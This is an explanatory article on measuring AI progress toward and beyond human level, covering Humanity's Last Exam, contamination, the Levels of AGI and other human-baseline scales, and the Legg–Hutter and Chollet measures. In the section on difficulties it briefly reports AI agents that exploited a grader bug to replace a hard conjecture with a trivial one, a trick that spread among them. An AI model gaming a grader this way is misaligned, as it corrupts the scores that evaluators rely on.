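# Benchmarks for superhuman general intelligence: measuring AI progress up to and beyond the greatest human minds

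## What a benchmark is and why superhuman ability is hard to measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. It needs an answer key or some other way to decide whether a response is right. It also needs a comparison group, usually people, because a score of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing whether a school-leaver would get 20% or 95%.

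Testing an AI system is easiest when the testers are better than the system at the task, because they know the correct answers. As AI systems match and then surpass the best people in a field, testers lose that advantage, and methods that worked well for decades start to fail.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that needs no answer key. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to tell which is which. The Turing test cannot measure ability above human level, because to pass, a machine would have to hide any ability that would give it away, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers instantly.

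### Humanity's Last Exam

A modern benchmark looks more like a university examination. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe one such test, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It has 2,500 public questions, which nearly 1,000 specialists wrote in more than a hundred subjects. One question requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Another is about how many tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest have a short, exact answer that a program can compare with the key.

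The organisers wanted questions that AI could not yet answer, so they tried each one on several leading models and rejected it if the models got it right. They kept a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees improved these and cut them to about 6,000, from which the organisers chose the final set.

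This filter largely explains why the first scores were so low. In early 2025 GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, scored 2.7%, and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 8.0%. The organisers had picked questions that models of GPT-4o's generation failed, so its score does not mean that it knew 2.7% of what experts know. The organisers also warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero, since a model sometimes gets the right answer by luck.

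Scores then rose fast. The 2025 figures below come from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, and the 2026 figures from Anthropic's own documents, which R&D World (2026), a trade magazine, put side by side.

| Model | Date | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early 2025 | 2.7% | – |
| o1 | early 2025 | 8.0% | – |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 25.3% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% |
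| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 59.0% | 64.5% |

The 64.7% score also tops Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. But the 59.0% is the fair comparison with GPT-4o's 2.7%, because neither model could search the web or run code in those tests. The software around a model during a test, called its harness, can add several points to its score. More time to think can too. Accuracy on HLE rose steadily as models wrote longer chains of reasoning, up to about 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and then fell.

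Chance also affects scores. If a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *n* = 2,500, that is 1.1 percentage points for o1 (*p* = 0.08) and 1.9 points for a model near 60%, so the gap between the two Claude models in the table could be due to chance.

The comparison group is also strange, because at least one person knew the answer to each question, but surely nobody could answer most of them. A perfect score would match the combined knowledge of about a thousand people, which no individual has ever had.

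On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined version of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on HLE-Diamond on 17 November, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's last leader on the original exam, as of August, was Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% (*All evaluations*).

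### Saturation and contamination

Benchmarks can stop being useful in two ways. The first is saturation, when the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish them. For example, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June 2026, according to R&D World's table. That difference is only two or three repairs, so either model might score higher if the test were repeated. Such scores also don't show how far the systems' abilities exceed what the test can measure.

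HLE was created because leading models had saturated MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, by scoring above 90%. Benchmarks now become saturated and get replaced very quickly. On 4 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its index because models had saturated it, and less than two months later the firm overhauled the index again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

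Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The answer to the hummingbird question is a single number. If the question and its answer were on a web page in the training data, a model could reproduce the number without any knowledge of anatomy, and its score would still go up.

The HLE organisers kept back a private set of questions for this reason. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably memorised some of the public ones. The organisers also separately list models released after the exam, since the developers of those models could have seen the questions.

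Answers can also leak when a model can search the web during the test. Zoom AI warns that search engines have indexed copies of HLE, which may inflate the scores of agents that do not filter their search results. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 documentation, the company blocked known sources that discuss the exam when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. It also had another model read every transcript for signs of a looked-up answer and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

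The more general remedy is to keep questions or answers secret. Since October 2026, 60% of Artificial Analysis' index has been based on private questions or answers. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

### Three goals that people confuse

People often talk about "superhuman AI" without distinguishing between beating people at one task, matching people at most tasks, and exceeding the best people at nearly all tasks.

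Chess engines have played better than the best humans for decades, and their ability is easy to measure because the rules of the game determine who won, without an answer key or an expert judge. Since no human can compete with them any more, engines play each other, and their ratings keep climbing. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that perfect play would require searching more positions than any computer could handle. The rating scale therefore has no known top, and a rating compares an engine with its rivals rather than with perfect play.

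Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system roughly as capable as a median person on most cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that exceeds humans at virtually everything. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, explicitly exclude systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only a single domain.

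These achievements need not arrive in a neat order. Current models already outdo people in many respects but fail at things most people find easy, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the academic Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", where "jagged" refers to this uneven profile. We should therefore expect a long list of superhuman results in separate fields around the arrival of AGI, so such a list is weak evidence of superintelligence.

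### Four difficulties

A test of whether a system exceeds the best people at nearly everything has to deal with four problems that chess mostly avoids.

Testers can compare an AI system with ordinary adults, then graduates, then professors, and finally the few best specialists alive. If the system beats them all, testers learn only that it is better than everyone, not by how much. They could compare it with a whole organisation of experts working for years, but Genewein and colleagues judge that this would produce "completely impractical" benchmarks.

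People also write the answer keys, which limits what a score can measure. Full marks on HLE mean that a system's answers match what the contributors believed when they wrote the questions. A system with more knowledge than the contributors could not score higher, and might even lose marks. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a flawless system scores 95%, while a system that repeats all the experts' mistakes scores 100%. This is a practical concern. Artificial Analysis had to revise ambiguous or erroneous questions when it updated its test of factual knowledge in October 2026.

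With a key, at least, a weak grader can mark a strong candidate. The HLE organisers used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, as their judge, and it needed no expertise in ancient inscriptions. It only had to recognise that two forms of an answer, such as a decimal and a fraction, were the same. Take the key away and the grader has to assess the work on its merits, which it may not be able to do if the work is better than anything it could produce. (In mathematics a proof checker can sometimes stand in.)

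There may already be a hint of this. Claude Fable 5.2 beats the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 on many benchmarks, some by a wide margin. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 still leads on a few, including two tests of office work in which a judge rates the finished product without a fully objective scoring rule. Opus 5.5 may really be better at that work, or the judges may be unable to see what the stronger model has improved. The scores alone do not distinguish between these explanations, and the problem gets worse as the gap in ability between model and judge grows.

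Automated graders can also miss behaviour that their designers did not expect, and a capable system that searches hard enough can find such behaviour. Genewein and colleagues cite a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents found a bug that let them replace a hard conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick spread among the agents.

The last difficulty is measuring generality. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, so a system that got every mathematics question right and everything else wrong would score well above GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI say that a high score alone would not suggest AGI or the ability to do research without help, because the exam consists of closed questions with known answers.

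Models that succeed on hard questions can still fail easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a task, they averaged 85.8%. Much of that drop is expected from repetition alone, since four independent tries at 97% all succeed only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). But a person who can count the mugs in one picture can generally count them in the next. The errors were also far from evenly spread, with 73% of the wrong answers involving visual perception.

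Genewein and colleagues call the design of a finite, practical benchmark for general superhuman intelligence "an unsolved open problem". They see a problem with each of two possible approaches. Researchers could generate tests automatically, but nobody knows how to assemble a finite set of them that captures *general* ability. Researchers could instead set open-ended goals, such as scientific progress, but they would wait a long time for a few noisy results.

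### Why forecasters want intermediate marks

Even a reliable test for superintelligence would be of little use to a forecaster if it gave only a pass or a fail. If HLE had reported only whether a model reached 90%, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Mythos 5 would all have failed, and forecasters would not have seen scores rise from 2.7% to 59.0%.

Forecasters need to know the shape of such a climb. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. How this growth turns into ability is much less certain. Ability might grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between, and faster still if AI speeds up AI research. These possibilities lead to very different dates for superintelligence, and forecasters can tell which is happening only by measuring ability repeatedly along the way.

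A single threshold would also be hard to set, because a system with uneven abilities will cross different thresholds in different years. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum on which the exact thresholds for AGI and ASI matter less than the distance between them. They recommend that forecasters follow several indicators and revise often. Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, launched in October 2026, also uses a single continuous scale to track models over time. A scale for forecasting superintelligence needs some points above human level, because one that stops at the best living expert cannot show whether progress beyond that point speeds up or stalls.

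## Comparing AI with people, from the median adult to the best experts

Human performance is the most natural reference point for a scale of ability. Readers who have never heard of a test can still understand "better than half of adults", and can use it to compare a result in chemistry with one in translation. How far up the scale such comparisons remain useful depends on which people the testers measure and how they combine results from different abilities.

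### The Levels of AGI ladder

The best-known scale of this kind is "Levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Position* (2023). It has five levels of performance. Each applies both to narrow systems, which do one clearly defined task, and to general ones.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs |
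| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. A system's written English, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, not with everyone's. This distinction matters a great deal for rare skills. Suppose that 1% of adults can program, and that a system writes better code than half of them. It is Competent because it is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, but it would seem to be Virtuoso if it were compared with all adults, where it is at the 99.5th percentile. Even Morris and colleagues seem to confuse the two groups. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as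 Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but most people can't draw well, and professional illustrators would have been a harder comparison.

To reach a level as a general system, an AI has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues rated the September 2023 version of ChatGPT as Emerging because it was Competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. Their Competent AGI is slightly more demanding than AGI as defined here, because it uses the median of skilled people rather than of everyone.

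They did not specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but below 100%, because individual people are generally intelligent despite gaps in their abilities. The ladder also treats breadth as all or nothing. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the split between narrow and general in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and proposed five levels of generality instead.

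The gap between levels 4 and 5 makes it hard to track progress towards genius. If a million people have a skill, 10,000 of them are above the 99th percentile. They range from very good professionals to the most gifted specialist alive, so a system could improve from one end of that range to the other without changing level. The scale also has no levels above 5.

### DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

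Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar than Level 5, which requires a general system to beat every individual. To count as ASI under their definition, a system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It must do this on virtually all tasks, and perhaps ten times faster, in about a year.

This definition compares an AI system with a whole research field or a large corporation because the system may run as millions of copies at once, and a comparison with one person would raise the question of whether the copies count as one system or many. The 2010 limit keeps the human standard from rising as people get better tools and textbooks. Without it, in the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it for the answer.

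Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large group of humans could add nothing to its performance. They decided against this because it would set the bar even higher and might wrongly suggest that people would have no role left. Someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

Genewein and colleagues call such a comparison impractical as a benchmark, and a rough calculation shows why. Ten thousand experts working for ten years is 100,000 person-years for one task. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, that would cost $10 billion, and a test of generality would need many tasks. The experts would also have to forget everything they had learned since 2010, and the AI system would be ten years out of date by the time they finished.

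Testers can make a few such comparisons from the historical record, without testing more people. If thousands of specialists have spent decades on a problem without solving it, testers already know the human result. But such problems are unevenly spread across fields, and they are of little use for measuring ordinary abilities such as memory or attention.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

A cheaper approach is to give people and machines the same psychological tasks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

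- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

Two of the ten faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones at once. Each faculty divides into narrower abilities. Memory, for example, includes the ability to remember to do something later, such as buy milk on arriving at the shop. Burnell and colleagues suspect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

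The protocol has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, because a system that scores well on multiple-choice questions may be good at that format rather than at reasoning.

In the next stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

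Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles. To combine many tasks into one score per faculty, testers could take a simple average or use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together.

Giving AI systems and people equal access to tools is difficult. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. But testing a model without its usual tools does not test the product that people use. Burnell and colleagues would generally test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same ones. Similarly, Morris and colleagues argue that the most informative comparison for a self-driving car is with a driver who has modern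 safety aids, because that is the driver the car would replace.

The framework from Burnell and colleagues is more a plan for a benchmark than a finished one, and the profiles they plot are of hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so AI systems may have been trained on them.

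### A Definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) went further and scored two real models. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten domains of ability drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over more than a century by studying which test results tend to correlate. Each domain is worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

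| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The 30-point gain came from seven domains, mainly reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Scores in the other three did not change. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience, such as the plot of a film or a user's correction. Scores also stayed the same on retrieval, which includes the ability to recall facts without making them up.

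In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for any 2026 model. Part of the reason may be that the definition is a long list of tasks, and people have to check by hand whether a system can do them, rather than a dataset that a program can run. Testers can use the best test available for each ability, but two teams could choose different tests and get different totals.

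The scale also ends at the level of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out the combined expertise of many such people. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so later progress there cannot raise the score. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that constructed a proof about how solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. That system would also get 10 points.

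The choice of domains also affects the total. The AGI score gives speed as much weight as reasoning. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind leave speed out of their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware, and suggest measuring it separately. They make social cognition a whole faculty, whereas the AGI score treats understanding what other people believe as one part of on-the-spot reasoning, worth only a few points at most. A system with poor social skills would therefore look worse in DeepMind's profile than in the AGI score.

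### Finding the best people

A percentile is only as reliable as the human sample it is based on. Burnell and colleagues warn that even a very representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

Suppose the testers want their sample to include at least one person with a one-in-10,000 talent. If they pick *n* people at random, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

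A random sample of 1,000 people has a 9.5% chance of including at least one person with a one-in-10,000 talent. Raising that chance to 95% requires ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999), or about 30,000 people. About 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people have a talent at that level, and the best living specialist in a field is far rarer.

Even the 99th percentile is imprecise in a sample of 1,000, because it depends on the ten best people. By chance, about 4 to 16 people in the sample will be above the population's true 99th percentile. A system that appears to be at the 99th percentile could therefore be between about the 98.4th and the 99.6th. The sample's top score is even less precise, since it depends on one person. Burnell and colleagues considered asking a system to match that score in every faculty, but noted that its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

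Testers can instead recruit outstanding people. This gives them a demanding comparison, but they can't calculate a percentile without knowing how rare the recruits are. Competitive chess has ratings for nearly all its serious players. Most other fields lack such ratings, so recruiters would have to rely on prizes and reputation, which reflect success at other tasks, often many years earlier.

A sensible human baseline would use a random sample of people for the lower part of the scale and specialists for the top. The published results should describe each group, how the testers chose its members, and the spread of their scores. A single figure for "human performance" leaves out most of this. A model that scores 20% higher than the average person could be at the 60th percentile or above everyone who took the test, depending on how much people's scores vary.

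### Being excellent at everything

Suppose the testers have solved the sampling problem and know exactly where the 99th percentile lies in each of the ten faculties. If a system reaches that level in all ten, how many people could do the same?

If the abilities were independent, the answer would be 0.01¹⁰, or one person in 10²⁰. Only around 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so almost certainly no such person would ever have existed. But people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The table shows how much this changes the answer, assuming for simplicity that each ability follows a bell curve and that every pair of abilities has the same correlation (0 means no relation and 1 means they always go together).

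| Correlation between abilities | Above the median in all ten | Above the 99th percentile in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 0.3 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 14 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |

How rarely people reach the 99th percentile in every faculty depends heavily on the correlation between faculties. At a correlation of 0.5, a sample of 1,000 people would have only about a 1% chance of including anyone who does. So a system at the 99th percentile in everything would have almost no human equal as an all-rounder, even though one person in a hundred would still beat it in each faculty.

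Being above the median in everything is rarer than it sounds. At a correlation of 0.5, shown in the middle column, ten people in eleven fall below the median in at least one ability. An AI system that passed this test for AGI would already have a more even set of abilities than most people in the sample.

The same reasoning applies more strongly to genius. A system that only equalled the best mathematician, the best novelist and the best diplomat would already be superhuman in breadth, because no person has ever had that range. Genewein and colleagues agree that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, and they place it between their definitions of AGI and ASI. A large organisation can have that breadth by employing all three specialists, which is another reason to compare an ASI with groups.

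A benchmark that extends to genius level needs to report breadth and depth separately. Otherwise, "better than any human" could mean either that a system is a better all-rounder than any person or that it beats the leading specialists at their own work, which are very different achievements.

### Averages and weakest scores

Ten scores are hard to track over time, so people want a single number. The simplest ways to get one are to average the scores or take the lowest, and these can give very different impressions.

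An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten domains equally, so a system with full marks in nine and none in memory storage would score 90%. It might still be unable to do a job that requires remembering what it learned the day before. If its score were that of its weakest domain, the system would get 0, which would be a better warning to an employer.

But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0 as well. A forecaster who looked only at the weakest score would see no progress between 2023 and 2025, even though the average more than doubled.

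The lowest score is also more vulnerable to measurement error. A system whose true ability is exactly at the human median in each of ten faculties has an even chance of scoring above the median in any one of them. If the errors are independent, it will score above the median in all ten only once in 1,024 attempts (0.5¹⁰), so its lowest score will nearly always understate its ability. Longer tests make the errors smaller, but the lowest of ten noisy scores still tends to be too low.

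A compromise is to count the domains in which a system passes a fixed mark. GPT-4 got at least half of the points in two domains, and GPT-5 did so in five. The count shows this progress, and a system can't make up for a lack of memory by excelling at mathematics.

The average score is better for following a trend, but the weakest score matters more for judging whether a system matches people at everything, because one serious weakness would disprove that claim. The more advanced profiles in Burnell and colleagues' framework therefore require a given percentile in all ten faculties.

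### Easy questions and uneven ability

Even a score for one ability is an average over questions, so it can hide failures that would surprise people who rely on the system. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to find such failures. It has 136 families of questions, each with one original and three close variants made by, for example, renaming things or rearranging a picture. To pass a family under the strictest rule, a model has to give 16 correct answers, four to each question.

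| Test-taker | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| Human raters | 90.8% (original questions only) | not measured |

The five best models get 16 answers in a row right an average of 85.8% of the time, because their errors cluster on certain questions. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, that figure would be only about 61%. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and on all four tries for 97.5% of the questions, so most of its failures come from questions it reliably gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from inconsistent answers.

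Twelve of the 18 models did better on a single try than the average human rater, on questions that Kelly and colleagues had chosen because people find them easy. The raters worked alone, with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the reviewer attributed all their mistakes on the final questions to human error rather than ambiguous wording. The selection also somewhat favored the raters, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least three of the four people who tried it got it right.

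The results show that a model's single-try score is a poor guide to whether it will succeed every time. They do not show that models are less reliable than people, because there is no human baseline under the strict rule. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of being right on each try, they would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because someone who understands a question will usually get it right again.

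How Kelly and colleagues selected questions also makes the models look worse, as selection did on Humanity's Last Exam. They kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it at least once. But most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so newer models seem to share the weaknesses of earlier ones.

People and models tend to find different kinds of question hard. Kelly and colleagues compared their accuracy across 19 kinds and found a rank correlation of −0.64, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and −1 the exact reverse. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had particular trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. The researchers had looked for questions that models fail, so the exact correlation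 would probably be different for a random selection of tasks.

More thinking time helps with some of these weaknesses but not others. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score on mathematical and algorithmic questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. Longer reasoning helps little when a model cannot make out details in an image, such as which keys on a ring overlap, and the score on visual questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

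This jaggedness makes any single human mark misleading, because the same model can be far above the median adult at deduction and below a child at counting keys. But some of the jaggedness may come from using human performance as the scale. If the scale were based on AI models instead, people would have the uneven profile, excellent at counting mugs and oddly poor at simple logic. Genewein and colleagues list it as an open question whether jaggedness is a fundamental property of AI or an artefact of comparing it with human performance. Human scores alone cannot settle this, because the question is whether the human scale itself produces the jaggedness.

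## Measures of general intelligence that do not depend on human scores

If human performance distorts the scale, researchers need another way to choose and weight tasks. Some have looked for one in the theory of computation. Others measure how fast a system learns instead of how much it can already do.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both now work at Google DeepMind, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this definition into a formula:

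Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be a program or a person pressing keys.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that tells the agent how well it is doing.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total can never exceed 1.
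- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Its name is Kolmogorov complexity.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. In the formula, each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. IQ tests count 10 as the right answer, so they already reward a preference for simple rules.

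Suppose only three environments exist and two agents try them. One agent is a chess program that plays perfect chess but presses buttons at random. The other is a simple learner that soon works out which buttons give rewards but can't play chess.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
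| Buttons pay only if the agent alternates | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Weighted total (Υ)** | | | **0.079** | **0.138** |

The simple learner scores higher because perfect chess adds only 0.001 to the total. A real program for the rules of chess would be far longer than 10 bits, so chess would have practically zero weight. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

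The measure has no human ceiling because its formula does not refer to people. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat such a "Universal AI" as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. Nobody knows where people would fall on this scale. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not do much better than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

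No one can calculate the score exactly, even with unlimited computing power, because doing so requires finding the shortest program for each environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those never finish running, and no general method can tell which.

The score also depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language in which we write the programs. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess might take 1 bit, while the "one button pays" game takes 4 bits and the alternating game 6. With those weights, the chess program scores 0.54 and the simple learner 0.07, which reverses the ranking.

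A short program can translate programs from one language to another, so a change of language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any K. But a difference of only 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, which do well in many kinds of environment. They acknowledge that nobody has found an elegant way to choose the right machine.

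*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to link intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. Without that principle, halving the weights is only a convention, and other conventions would rank agents differently.

### Approximations that a computer can run

In 2010 José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" intelligence test for any kind of agent, even an extraterrestrial one. An examiner could stop it at any time and get a score, which would be more accurate the longer the test ran. They suggested testing an agent in a random sample of environments.

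*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents a working test based on the same idea, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test software generates random bits until they form a complete program, then uses that program as an environment. A given program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs appear more often. The testers can then average the agent's rewards without calculating K.

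Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as their reference machine. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, because some programs never stop. They also ran each environment twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent that acts at random scores zero.

They tested several learning algorithms, most of them in 10,000 sampled environments. With 100,000 turns per environment, the ranking matched their expectations. An agent that only tracked each action's average reward scored just above random, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest. But MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead when the agents had fewer turns. Someone must therefore decide how long to let an agent learn, even though the test is based on pure mathematics.

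The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness made small changes to BF, but they did not try a very different reference machine. It is also unclear whether a high AIQ would indicate useful abilities. The environments are random programs, and many of the 30-symbol programs looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. A system could become much better at such puzzles without improving at chemistry or diplomacy. Legg and Veness suggest that a reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would make the test more realistic, but it would be far harder to build.

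Legg and Veness describe a related test, in small environments with random rules, in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. They suspect that algorithms are better suited than people to random patterns. If so, systems could score well above people on such a test, but those scores would be weak evidence of superhuman general intelligence.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

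In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He argued that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise it with enough training data. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that this efficiency takes account of a system's prior knowledge, its experience with the task, and how far it has to generalise. If two beginners with the same background become equally good at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 100,000, the faster learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

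Agents that learn fast also tend to score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure, since an agent that wastes its early turns usually collects less reward. But Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out other kinds of efficiency. They write that if a rat could solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

Although Chollet's definition does not mention people, the ARC-AGI benchmarks based on it consist of tasks that people can solve. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop, uses such tasks because it treats the human mind as the only proof that general intelligence is possible. The tasks require only "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist or that one shape can be inside another. They leave out language and school subjects because these would favour a system that had read more.

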